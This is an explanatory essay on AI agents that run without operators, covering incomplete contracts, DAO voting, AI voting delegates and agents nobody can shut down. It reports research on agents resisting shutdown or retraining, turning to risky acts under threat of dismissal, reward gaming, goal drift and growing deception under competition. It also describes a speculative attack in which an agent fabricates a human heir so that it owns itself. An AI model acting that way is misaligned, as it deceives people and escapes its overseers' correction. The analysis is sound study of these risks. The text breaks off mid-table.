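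Some supporters of decentralised technology oppose agents without operators. In February 2026 a developer announced an agent that could support itself financially and replicate. Buterin replied that lengthening the "feedback distance" between people and AI was bad for the world, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026). He said that doing so currently produced "slop" instead of solving useful problems, and that with more powerful AI it would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome hostile to humanity. He sees Ethereum's purpose as freeing people, not creating something that acts on its own while their situation stays the same or gets worse.

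### Who bears the harm

A defender of sealed agents could reply that the stakes are often small. An agent that runs a game character or manages $500 can't do much damage to its users, especially if its code limits what it can spend.

A second reply is that the participants have consented. The manager at the decentralised finance company said that experienced cryptocurrency users treat money put into an agent as "fun tokens" and don't really care if they lose it. Someone who sells financial products is not the most reliable source on how customers feel about losses, and most of the wallets that Yu and colleagues studied lost money. Still, adults are allowed to gamble, and a buyer who understands that nobody can fix the agent has little ground to complain that it wasn't fixed.

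The best argument for giving up control of an agent is that its operator may be corrupt. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that an insider steals all of a $1 million fund, an expected loss of $50,000 a year. A sealed agent that makes 1,000 payments of $500 a year and sends 2% of them to the wrong party loses $10,000. The depositors are better off with the agent, even though nobody can reverse its 20 mistakes a year. But if an attacker could trick the agent into emptying the fund, a 5% chance of that each year would raise its expected loss to $60,000 and make it the worse choice.

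There are also options between having a corrupt operator and having none. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable an agent is, and describes five roles for users, from directing the work to observing it. The DAO's members could take one of these roles, the approver, by letting the agent make small payments alone and requiring several members to approve large ones, without giving any one member the key.

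All three replies concern people who chose to deal with the agent, and they are much weaker when the agent harms outsiders. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its income may find that crime pays better than honest work. People already use language models for spam and phishing (tricking someone into revealing a password or sending money). An agent can also hurt outsiders legally, such as by taking work from freelance programmers and driving down their pay. The essay *agency and agents* concludes from recent incidents that an agent can pursue a plan over time and "involve real people without being asked".

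The victim of a phishing email never consented, so the second reply fails completely. Limiting only the agent's budget doesn't keep the stakes small, because sending thousands of emails costs little and a single victim could lose their savings. The small-stakes reply works only if the code also restricts what the agent can do to other people, as the limit of one post did for Azuki.

The argument about corrupt operators mostly fails too. Sealing the agent protects its depositors from theft but leaves the phishing victim with nobody to complain to. Even a corrupt operator might have stopped the emails under threat of a lawsuit. And as Qu and colleagues point out, a corrupt builder could give an agent a goal such as fraud from the start, which the enclave would then protect from interference.

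Even the whistleblower platform can harm outsiders, because it accuses people. If the agent misreads a document and names the wrong official, that official needs someone to correct the report, but a design that prevents a government from deleting reports also prevents anyone else from removing the false accusation.

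## How does an agent depart from the wishes of the person who launched it?

An agent can act against its principal's wishes even if nobody attacks it and every component works. The simplest case has one principal who knows what she wants. Suppose Ana, a retired maths teacher, launches an agent that gives cheap online lessons to teenagers and pays its own bills from the fees. She seals it in an enclave and gives up every override so that no company can later take it over and raise the price. A few years later, the agent may be doing something she would never have launched it to do.

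### Instructions as incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have long studied how one person gets another to do a job properly, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies that work to AI. A complete contract would set the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can write one, because people fail to foresee some situations, covering all the others would take too long, and some things that matter, such as how well a pupil understood a lesson, are hard to prove to a court. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

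One example is a robot that is rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot knocks it over. A person whose contract doesn't mention vases either would walk around it, because law and custom add terms that nobody wrote down. Someone who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, may lose the job and will probably feel ashamed. People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose and expect to renegotiate once they know more.

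Today's language models should do better than that robot, since they have learned much about law and custom from human writing. But they can't know what only Ana knows, or what she has yet to decide. Her instructions might not specify whether to refuse a pupil who keeps asking for the answers. An operator settles such questions as they come up. Hu and Fangting extend the contract argument by claiming that the principal's continued presence fills the gaps, because someone notices when the agent goes wrong and corrects it.

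Suppose the exam board drops a topic and the tutoring agent keeps teaching it. If Ana read the lesson logs every Sunday, her pupils would waste a week at most. If nobody checks, they waste time until the agent detects the change or they leave. Customers can partly substitute for a principal, but they complain only about what they can see and dislike, and a teenager may be delighted with a tutor that gives him the answers.

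In contract theory, somebody must also have the authority to decide whatever the contract leaves open. One standard result is that this authority should go to the party whose decisions matter most to the joint outcome. Sometimes the best arrangement is to sell the business to the worker, who then keeps the profit and so has a strong reason to run it well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say the equivalent for an AI would be to make its goal everything people value about the outcome, instead of a narrow target. Ana has handed over the business's income and decisions, but her instructions contain only part of what she values.

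### Rewarding the wrong thing

Say Ana told the agent to maximise the number of exercises that pupils answer correctly. The quickest way to raise that number is to set easy exercises. OpenAI ran into the same problem when it rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The boat kept circling to hit the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Similarly, a garage that pays its mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to report faults in cars that have none.

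There may be no better measure than correct answers, because understanding is hard to count. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a 1991 result by the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed that a strong reward for the easily measured part of a job can take effort away from the rest. It can therefore be better to pay a teacher a fixed salary than to pay by test scores. Ana might likewise get better lessons by asking the agent to teach well without giving it a score to raise. But then somebody has to judge whether the lessons are good, and she has given up the power to act on that judgement. If she keeps the score, the agent's records will show steady success while its pupils learn less.

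### Earning a living

Even with good instructions, the agent has to cover its costs. Suppose it can do 20 jobs a day and its daily costs are $30. A lesson earns $1.50, so 20 lessons exactly cover the costs. Pupils will also pay $4 for a finished piece of homework, which Ana would hate. If costs rise to $40, the agent can break even by writing four pieces of homework and giving 16 lessons. At $60, it has to write 12 pieces of homework and can give only eight lessons. It is still teaching as much as it can afford to, but most of its work is now helping pupils cheat.

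If costs fell back to $30, an agent that had kept its purpose would return to giving lessons, but one that had come to treat making money as its permanent goal would keep writing homework. Researchers call this second failure intrinsification.

In their *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) looked for early signs of goal drift in a simulated investment fund. They told agents that the fund's real aim was to cut carbon emissions, but to maximise profit first, until the fund reached a certain size. After that, the agents were supposed to sell the polluting companies and buy cleaner ones. All four models, including GPT-4o, strayed further from the real aim when the profit phase had lasted longer, though some strayed much more than others. This seems to have happened partly because the models repeated the pattern of their earlier actions.

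Those models are now old, and newer ones hold to their goals more reliably. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models or variants and GPT-4o-mini by putting each in charge of a similar fund, with profit as the aim and a stream of messages urging it to care about emissions. Only GPT-4o-mini drifted much from that aim over 30 trading quarters. But when the researchers gave some of the newer models the records of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted, several drifted too. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently resisted across the tests.

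This matters for an agent that runs for years, because it will probably outlast the model it started with. Ana's agent might switch to a much better model in 2028, and the new model would read a memory full of homework jobs and treat them as its normal work. Menon and colleagues also tried to correct agents by changing their instructed goal from profit to emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently missed the change. A version of the same Claude model that reasoned at length before acting usually followed it. So even if a principal can still edit the instructions, the agent may follow its history instead.

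Agents in other studies have departed from their users' wishes when their own survival was at stake, which it was not in these trading tests. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) includes a case study of a financial agent that handled a company's accounts properly until it faced dismissal if the losses continued, and then turned to risky behaviour. Agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) became less likely to fetch treasure as instructed when the route crossed lethal poison. In *SurvAIval* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues found that 15 models resisted their own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining in 26.4% of test episodes, with rates ranging from 4% to 64% across models.

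Ana's agent could end up writing homework without any such tendency, because it has to stay solvent to keep teaching. Qu and colleagues expect that training a model to respect law and ethics would reduce, but not eliminate, the chance that it chooses abusive work that pays well. An agent that refuses homework jobs when lessons no longer cover its costs will go bankrupt, leaving its customers to agents that accept those jobs.

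### Selection by bankruptcy

Suppose 100 agents each start with $1,000 and spend $30 a day. Fifty act honestly and earn $25 a day. The other fifty promote worthless tokens and earn $60 a day.

| Day | Each honest agent has | Each promoter has | Agents still running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 50 honest, 50 promoters |
| 100 | $500 | $4,000 | 50 honest, 50 promoters |
| 200 | $0 | $7,000 | 50 promoters |

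After 200 days only the promoters are left. No agent changed its aims, misread an instruction or learned to deceive, so keeping every agent perfectly faithful to its original goal would not have changed the result.

The example depends on the honest agents falling short by $5 a day. If they earned $31 a day, all of them would survive, however rich the promoters became. A principal could also cover an agent's shortfall for $1,825 a year, even if the agent were sealed, because anyone can send money to its wallet. But somebody would have to notice that the agent was running out of money. The promoters' income may not last, because people who lose money on worthless tokens tend to stop buying them.

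The pressure is stronger when agents can copy themselves. Suppose the honest agents earn $35, enough to make a profit, and every agent copies itself whenever it has saved the $1,000 that a copy costs. The honest group doubles in 200 days, while the promoters double about every 33 days. If demand kept up, there would be about 100 honest agents and 3,200 promoters after 200 days. The honest share would have fallen from half to 3%, even though no agent had gone bankrupt.

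*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment close to this second version. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their standing instructions, solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. The other had no fine but charged agents one unit for every fragment of text they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable survivors.

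Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market with fines. It fell to 10% in the market that charged for text, because the model calculates better when it writes out its working, and the agents that did so went bankrupt. One set of surviving instructions began "You are a silent calculator". Nobody had told the agents how the market paid or whether their answers were right. When the researchers removed agents at random instead, accuracy rose to 67%. That rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting the instructions did not by itself make the agents worse.

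So selection can make agents better or worse, depending on what customers pay for and can check. The experiment used only one model and one kind of arithmetic problem, its agents never dealt with each other, and it measured wrong answers rather than lies. But it does show that bankruptcy and copying can change how a population behaves without any agent planning it.

### Does competition make models deceptive?

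In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied a more direct pressure, training a model on whatever its audience prefers. They had two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different biographies commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version. In the variant shown below, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

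A separate model, GPT-4o, checked messages from before and after training for five kinds of bad behaviour. Each figure is the share of messages in which it found that behaviour.

| Behaviour | Qwen, before and after | Llama, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading product claims | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Campaign disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
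| Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |
| Disinformation in news posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, is for Qwen's news posts and amounts to about three more disinformation posts in every hundred. Qwen's misleading pitches rose from roughly nine to 13 out of 1,024. Training also made the messages modestly more persuasive. The trained Qwen model's news posts beat those of its untrained version about 57.5% of the time. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

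El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by demographics such as age and income instead of biographies. Misleading sales claims and populism increased again but, on average, campaign disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. The evidence that competing for approval leads to exaggeration is therefore stronger than the evidence that it leads to outright falsehood.

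An agent can also adapt without training, by rewriting its own instructions. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had six models bid for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. Each bidder had a private description of its real abilities, and a client, played by GPT-4o, chose a winner based only on the bidders' public statements. The bidders then reviewed what had happened and revised their instructions once. When the bidders weren't told whether they could lie, GPT-5's share of deceptive turns rose from 64% to 78%, and its success rate rose from 6% to 48%.

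Competition was not the only source of this dishonesty, since each of the six models told at least one falsehood in at least 84% of sessions before any revision. Ying and colleagues also steered some agents towards truthful strategies. One of these, a Gemini agent, won every contract, but it still deceived in about 40% of its turns and made more false claims per session than agents without such guidance typically did. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether an honest bidder can win.

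Price wars seem especially damaging. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), five AI firms sold the same product over 365 simulated days, and leading models failed to keep the market stable. Bankruptcy rates differed between models, and specially trained agents did better. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put AI sellers under pressure from rising fees, debt or a price war. When buyers could judge sellers only by reputation, sellers deceived them to a similar extent under all three pressures. Warrants, which are guarantees attached to sellers' claims, almost eliminated deception under fees and debt but not during the price war.

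*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reviews earlier findings that agents behave worse once honesty is no longer rewarded, and proposes penalties for a marketplace operator to impose. Such remedies usually need someone to run the market. On a network without an operator, the penalties would have to be built into the protocol.

Researchers disagree about how close AI is to evolving outside human control. Maarten Boudry accepts that this would be a serious threat but argues that warnings have overstated how near it is. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answers that the possible harm is too great to wait for certainty. It cites tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by breaking into other machines, but concedes that this is not yet a result of evolution. To evolve outside human control, the copies would also have to earn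 an income. None of Spore.fun's descendants did so for long, even with help from their developers.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, think the useful distinction is between "breeder" settings, which people control, and open "ecosystem" settings. They want a measurable test of when an AI system has become evolvable enough to need special controls. The first version of the 100-agent example might pass such a test as safe, because nothing in it copies itself or mutates. The honest agents disappeared only because they went bankrupt, which could happen in any market where agents pay their own costs.

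### Agents that outlive their principals

Ana gave up control on purpose. Other principals may lose it by dying or losing their private keys, and a DAO may lose it when its members stop voting. Hu and Fangting point out that nothing on a blockchain records when this happens, so the wallet still pays for computing and the agent keeps working. They imagine a dead man whose agent goes on trading while his family has a death certificate, a will and a court order but nowhere to serve them.

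They call such agents feral, after domesticated animals that establish populations in the wild. They argue that with nobody to notice or correct mistakes, the agent will gradually stray from the purpose its owner wrote down, until it does only what keeps it solvent. Free-ranging cats kill an estimated 1.3 to 4 billion birds a year in the United States because they are good hunters. A feral agent might likewise do harm by being good at what its owner built it for.

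This is speculative design, which uses invented objects and events to expose problems early. Hu and Fangting do not report an actual agent that went feral after its principal died. Biology also gives some reason for caution. According to *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of research on feral animals and plants, domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in nature, although some manage it. Many abandoned agents would probably fail quickly, when a company withdrew the model they used or a supplier raised its prices, so the argument concerns the few that would survive.

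In August 2026 Hu and Fangting proposed a fictional remedy. Ethereum's developers publish shared technical rules as numbered documents called ERCs, and the pair wrote an imitation, ERC-42424, with the date 20 February 2035. It requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner, or a community that governs it, and a designated heir. When an owner dies, ownership passes on in four steps:

1. A registry of deaths confirms that the owner has died.
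2. The heir has a limited time to claim the agent.
3. If the heir does not claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner.
4. If too few people vote, the agent becomes common property under shared governance.

Hu and Fangting tested the idea by alternately defending and attacking the standard, with language models helping on both sides. An attacker could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead and take the agent, or suppress news of a real death so that whoever held the old keys kept the profits. Worst of all, someone who stood to gain a valuable agent would have a reason to kill its owner. To defend the standard, they required several independent witnesses who would lose money for lying, a period in which the supposedly dead person could object, and a delay before any transfer. Each fix brought back the kind of notary or court that blockchains were supposed to make unnecessary.

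The agent itself carries out the last attack. It buys identity credentials on the black market and hires people through online job platforms to sit for the fingerprint or face scans. It uses these to create a fictitious person, whom it names as its heir. When the real owner dies, ownership passes to this person, so the agent in effect owns itself, while the registry shows a lawful agent with a verified human owner. Hu and Fangting conclude that the contest between agents and identity checks has no end, because only a stricter check can stop a fake person, and the standard fails as soon as an agent can pass that check.

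Their game shows that such an attack is conceivable, but not how likely it is or whether a real registry would fail to detect it. A simpler weakness, which they acknowledge, is that nobody on a permissionless network has to adopt the standard, so the agents most in need of an owner could ignore it.

It might still help in ordinary cases, where the owner made no plans and the agent isn't trying to escape. Ethereum already has a proposal, ERC-7878, for recording a will that passes on tokens. A builder could also program an agent to stop taking work unless its owner signs in every 90 days. Hu and Fangting set termination aside because an heir would inherit no off switch, but a timer that starts before launch doesn't need an heir. However, the timer would shut down a useful agent whose owner had only lost a key, and it wouldn't help Ana, who wanted the lessons to continue without her.

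## Whose wishes should an agent follow when it serves many people?

Ana's tutoring agent had one principal, so her wishes could at least settle what it ought to do. A group may have no single set of wishes. Suppose a DAO with 1,000 members uses an agent to run ten holiday flats in an ordinary apartment building. The agent sets the prices, takes the bookings and pays the cleaners, and four groups have a stake in how it does so:

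- The founders wrote its instructions and want the business to grow.
- The token holders put in money, have all the votes and want the token's price to rise.
- The guests want cheap rooms, and can't vote unless they also own tokens.
- The neighbours hear suitcases on the stairs at 2 a.m. They never agreed to any of this, earn nothing from it and have no vote.

Founders usually own tokens too, but their interests can differ from those of other holders because they know sooner what the DAO is going to do. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a paper on democracy in DAOs, cites research in which people who managed proposals traded on inside information and beat the market by 9.5%. Other voters made no significant short-term gain.

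### A majority against every option

One answer is to let the members vote. Suppose the flats make a profit of $90,000, which the members can use to cut prices (A), lease more flats (B) or pay token holders (C). Three blocs each have a third of the votes.

| Bloc | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who stay in the flats | A | B | C |
| Founders and their allies | B | C | A |
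| Investors | C | A | B |

Of three blocs with equal votes, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whatever the agent does, members with two thirds of the votes would prefer something else. If the members vote on two options and then put the winner against the remaining one, the result depends on which two they vote on first.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
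|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | A against C | C |
| B against C | B | B against A | A |
| C against A | C | C against B | B |

The option left out of the first vote always wins, even though everyone votes honestly and nobody changes their mind. Whoever schedules the votes can therefore pick the outcome. If the DAO leaves the scheduling to its agent, the agent can pick the outcome through a process that will look democratic at every step.

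The Marquis de Condorcet described this cycle in 1785, and better voting rules do not fully remove the problem. A points system, for example, produces a three-way tie here that something else must break. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a general limit on methods for combining people's rankings of three or more options. If a method always gives a consistent group ranking and respects unanimous preferences, then either one voter dictates the result or the group's choice between two options can depend on how people rank a third.

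Many disagreements don't produce a cycle. If the members were choosing between nightly prices of $100, $120 and $140, and each preferred prices closer to their own favourite, the middle voter's favourite would win whatever order the votes were held in. But an instruction to "do what the members want" is incomplete, because the builder must also choose a voting procedure, and that choice can determine which option wins. It also matters who can add options. The members couldn't vote to soundproof the floors, which would help the neighbours, because nobody had put that option on the ballot.

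### One token, one vote

DAOs have a good reason to count tokens instead of people. If each wallet had one vote, one person could open a thousand wallets and cast a thousand votes. Weighting votes by tokens also gives more say to those with more money at risk.

Suppose one holder owns 40% of the flat-rental tokens, nine others own 2.5% each, and the remaining 990 members share 37.5%. The ten large holders always vote, but the small holders vote with only a tenth of their combined stake.

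| Holders | Share of all tokens | Tokens that vote | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| The largest | 40% | 40% | 60.4% |
| The next nine | 22.5% | 22.5% | 34.0% |
| The other 990 | 37.5% | 3.75% | 5.7% |

The largest holder decides every question alone. This rules out a cycle, but only because the agent follows the wishes of one person out of 1,000. The neighbours could buy tokens like anyone else, but they would be paying for a say over their own sleep and would still be outvoted.

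Real DAOs are close to this. In Uniswap, a large trading service, the biggest voter cast 46% of the votes on average between September 2020 and April 2022, although concentration fell during that period, according to *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025). Many DAOs let holders lend their votes to a delegate. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues found in *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) that the largest delegate had about 42% of the delegated voting power in the median DAO, and the ten largest had about 98%. In about two thirds of the DAOs where they could check, the largest delegate alone could meet the quorum, the minimum vote that makes a decision valid. These figures do not prove that anyone has captured the vote, because a delegate with 42% may represent thousands of willing holders.

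Turnout is low partly because of the voting rules. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 DAOs with large treasuries. Thirty-six required holders to register before voting, and in 32 of those, less than half of the eligible tokens were registered. For Uniswap, the paper's figures imply about 31%. Fifteen DAOs also made voters lock up their tokens for a set period, which favours people with a long-term interest in the project but excludes anyone who might need to sell. Five DAOs allowed votes from tokens that they had promised to employees or other insiders but not yet fully handed over.

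Founders and other insiders sometimes have enough votes to decide alone. *Slaying the Dragon* cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which insiders had this power in an average of 7.54% of them. Buyers of an agent's token may therefore be unable to change the agent's policy even while they lose money on the token, as most of the wallets in Yu and colleagues' study did.

### Buterin's engine and steering wheel

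Buterin blames the weakness of DAOs on a shortage of attention. Members cannot study hundreds of proposals, so they stay away or follow someone else. But he considers it dystopian to let an AI govern in their place, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. He instead proposes "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel", where people supply the judgement and AI applies it to more cases than they could handle.

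One version is called distilled human judgement. The post *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, by an Ethereum Foundation employee, compares it to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but time for only 100. AI models grade all 1,000, and the teacher uses the 100 hand-graded assignments to check which models to rely on.

Deep Funding used this approach to divide money among the software projects that Ethereum depends on. Expert jurors compared pairs of contributions, and models extended their judgements to tens of thousands of links between projects. *The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay by a participant, reports that a year of work produced only about 600 data points. Just one juror had judged 64.5% of the comparisons, and the margin of error was about 11 points either way, so the data were too noisy to show which model followed the jury best. The few jurors joined by nomination,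 invitation or application, which favoured people the organisers already knew, so most were insiders.

DeepGov, the project with configurable AI politicians, consulted a wider group. It ran in 2025 on Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, with $25,000 to give away. Its organisers first surveyed the community's values. According to *DeepGov*, their post about the results, participants broadly agreed on favouring projects that help the most people but disagreed about whether community participation in decisions should be a priority.

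The organisers found three clusters of opinion and built a politician for each. Panda favoured environmental balance, Luna favoured efficiency and Grant favoured equality. Each read every application and proposed a way to divide the money. The community could then elect one of them to control the fund.

*GG23 DeepGov*, the original plan, chose quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes for a candidate costs *n*² credits. Under the rules in *DeepGov Phase 3*, everyone started with 100 credits and received five more for each unit of past donations. If the unit was a dollar, someone who had given $480 had 2,500 credits, which bought 50 votes for one candidate:

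$$\sqrt{100 + 5 \times 480} = 50$$

A person who had donated nothing could cast ten votes. The donor had 25 times as many credits but only five times as many votes, so money counted for less than in a token vote. This system is vulnerable to fake accounts, because somebody with 25 accounts would have 250 votes without donating anything, so DeepGov required a minimum score on an identity check.

Busy people can more realistically choose between three sets of values than judge hundreds of applications. But with one winner, the whole fund would be allocated according to values the other two clusters had voted against. The organisers could have avoided this by letting each politician allocate a share of the $25,000 in proportion to its votes.

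### A delegate for every member

In February 2026 Buterin proposed personal AI agents that learn from a user's past actions and vote in DAOs on that person's behalf. This description comes from *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a post by BeTrueCore, a rival project that prefers to have people vote themselves by secret ballot. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, but it doesn't give them time to read the proposals.

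If all 990 small holders in the holiday-flat DAO had delegates, the largest holder's share of the votes would fall from 60% to 40%, and the others could outvote that person by acting together. With the nine medium holders on their side, the small holders would need to vote only about 47% of their stake to do so. In a theoretical model described in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), influence was also more equal when artificial delegates replaced absent voters in decisions about a shared budget, and minorities got what they wanted more often.

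That model assumes that delegates can learn how their owners vote. The right test is how often a delegate votes as its owner would. *DAO-AI* (2025) instead measured how often its AI matched the final result, which it did on 92.5% of 3,382 DAO proposals, compared with 76.6% for the average human voter. An agent that copied the largest holder of the flat-rental tokens would match every result but represent nobody else. Most of the votes in the study were also lopsided, with about 94% of the tokens on the winning side.

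Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026), in *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a small Llama model six facts, such as age, education and ideology, about each of several thousand Americans and asked how each person had voted for president. For the 2020 election, both models were right about 85% of the time, and Claude's estimate of the overall Democratic share was off by only three points. But its estimate was 10.6 points too low among men and 3.5 points too high among women, which made the gender gap 3.6 times its real size.

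Asking the models five times and taking the majority answer didn't help, because they usually repeated their mistakes. Telling them to avoid under-representing the voter's racial or ethnic community made the results worse. It raised Claude's largest racial error in 2020 from 12.4 to 25.8 points, though this was for only 89 Native American voters. Leaving gender out of the descriptions reduced Claude's largest gender error by 42%, but leaving out race increased the average racial error by about the same percentage.

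A personal delegate would know far more than six facts about its owner. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes similar proxies for company shareholders, cites evidence that richer personal information makes models more accurate and less biased. But the owner might not notice the errors that remain. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (Fell, 2026), 12 people in the UK helped build agents to represent them on household energy. Ten strongly agreed that their agent did this well. But when each person and their agent answered new questions separately, some pairs agreed on everything and others on almost nothing.

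The agents also resembled one another more than the people did, and they never gave a neutral answer. Whenever an agent and its owner took opposite sides on charging electric cars more slowly when renewable power was scarce, the agent was in favour and the owner against. Twelve people are too few to estimate how common this is, but the study shows that owners could miss a bias the agents shared because each owner saw only one agent.

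Instructions can add to such a bias. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had models vote on behalf of 100 invented Americans, either by predicting each person's vote or by judging what would serve that person in the long run. On issues that divide experts, judging long-term interests moved the votes towards the model's own default opinion. Claude Sonnet's votes matched its default for 57% of the voters when it predicted and 72% when it judged. Across the models, support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On issues where experts mostly agree, the votes moved towards the experts' views. But the models already shared those views by default, so this shift could reflect either good judgement or the same bias.

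A shift of that size would matter in a token vote. Suppose the 990 small holders are evenly split on a proposal, and their delegates' votes shift 15 percentage points towards the model's default. That moves the votes of 5.6% of all tokens from one side to the other and changes the margin by about 11 points. The company that trained the model would have influenced the result without owning a token, and probably without intending to.

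Delegates that negotiate with one another create another inequality. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran 5,947 simulated discussions about how to divide a budget. People got a result closer to their wishes if their agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four other models. Wealthy members could therefore gain influence both by holding more tokens and by using a more persuasive agent. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), no current DAO limits the share of votes that AI agents may cast.

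Anthis and colleagues also asked 746 people to try being represented by an AI agent. Participants rated their satisfaction at 6.9 out of 10 when an agent spoke for them, 7.6 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents themselves, and 6.1 when a single AI interviewed them and then decided. But they were evenly split when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among humans.

*The Legitimacy Engine* suggests that an agent recommend how to vote on important matters and its owner approve or overrule each recommendation, while very small payments go through automatically. Fell's participants also wanted agents that gave advice before acting. But people want a delegate because they lack time, so many would probably approve whatever it recommended.

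### Limits that no vote may override

Even if every token holder had a perfect delegate, the neighbours would still have no vote. Suppose the holders of 90% of the tokens support renting the flats to stag parties, which would double the income and keep the building's residents awake every weekend. The agent could obey, or it could have a rule against disturbing the neighbours that no vote can change.

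The best argument for obeying members' votes is that somebody would have to write any rule that overrode them, and people disagree about what it should be. The founders might ban groups of more than four, which would keep out stag parties but also families with three children. Members can reverse a bad vote next month but would be stuck with a bad rule, especially in a sealed agent. Everyone who joined later would have to live with the founders' moral opinions. *The Legitimacy Engine* argues that even choosing what to measure is a value judgement, which people should be able to see, challenge and change.

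The argument for limits is that members can only vote away what belongs to them. They can give up their own profits but not their neighbours' sleep, just as ten friends can't vote to sell an eleventh person's car. A larger majority doesn't change this, and neither does having an agent carry out the decision. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) propose as a starting point that agents should not do anything that would be illegal for their human user. They add that agents should fit society's norms as well as their users' intentions.

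This is harder to apply when the user is a DAO with members in 30 countries. For the flats, the natural choice is the law of the city where they are, but an agent that trades or publishes online has no such location. The law also permits some serious harms, possibly including those caused by the stag parties.

Another idea is to give outsiders votes. Some democratic theorists hold that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. But a nearby hotel that loses customers is affected too, and the list of affected people changes with every decision. Forty neighbours would also lose to 1,000 members in a headcount. A small group facing serious harm needs a veto or a fixed protection more than it needs a few votes.

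The objection to limits is strongest when they protect members from their own choices or impose the founders' tastes. Members can vote on prices, profits and expansion, even if they choose foolishly. Limits are easier to defend when they prevent serious harm to people who never joined and cannot leave. Some harms to members also justify limits. The 990 small holders agreed that others could outvote them on how to run the business, but they presumably did not agree that the largest holder could vote to take the whole treasury.

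Such limits can be lifted if the people they protect agree. The neighbours might accept stag parties in return for soundproofing and $200 a month each, and the agent could then follow the members' vote. This works because the neighbours are a small, known group. An agent that emails strangers cannot get their consent in advance, so its members should not be able to vote to lift a ban on fraud.

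## What happens when nobody can stop an agent?

A ban on fraud does little good if nobody can stop an agent that breaks it. Suppose an agent that rents out holiday flats starts taking deposits for flats that don't exist. The police trace it to the woman who launched it, and a judge orders her to shut it down. She is willing to obey but can't, because she sealed the agent in an enclave and kept no key. The judge can fine her or send her to prison, but neither will stop the agent from taking deposits.

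Hu and Rong call this an incapacitation gap, where the authorities can identify someone but cannot stop the agent by acting against that person. In an accountability gap, no identifiable person or body can answer for the agent. Either gap can occur alone. If an anonymous person runs an agent on Amazon's cloud, Amazon can switch it off even if nobody ever answers for it. Someone can answer for the rental agent, but nobody can switch it off. Hu and Rong's own example is Tornado Cash, a service without AI that disguises where cryptocurrency came from. It kept running after a court sentenced one of its founders to prison.

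Stopping an agent and undoing what it has done are separate problems, and blockchains make both harder.

### What cryptocurrency adds

If an agent does harm with a credit card, a bank can block the card, reverse a payment and tell the police whose card it was. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, identify four properties of blockchains that remove these protections. They imagine an agent that is told to increase its holdings and launches a pyramid scheme, using a smart contract that pays earlier investors with later investors' money.

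| Property | Meaning | Effect on the pyramid scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | No bank or government can halt a transaction | Nobody can block the investors' payments |
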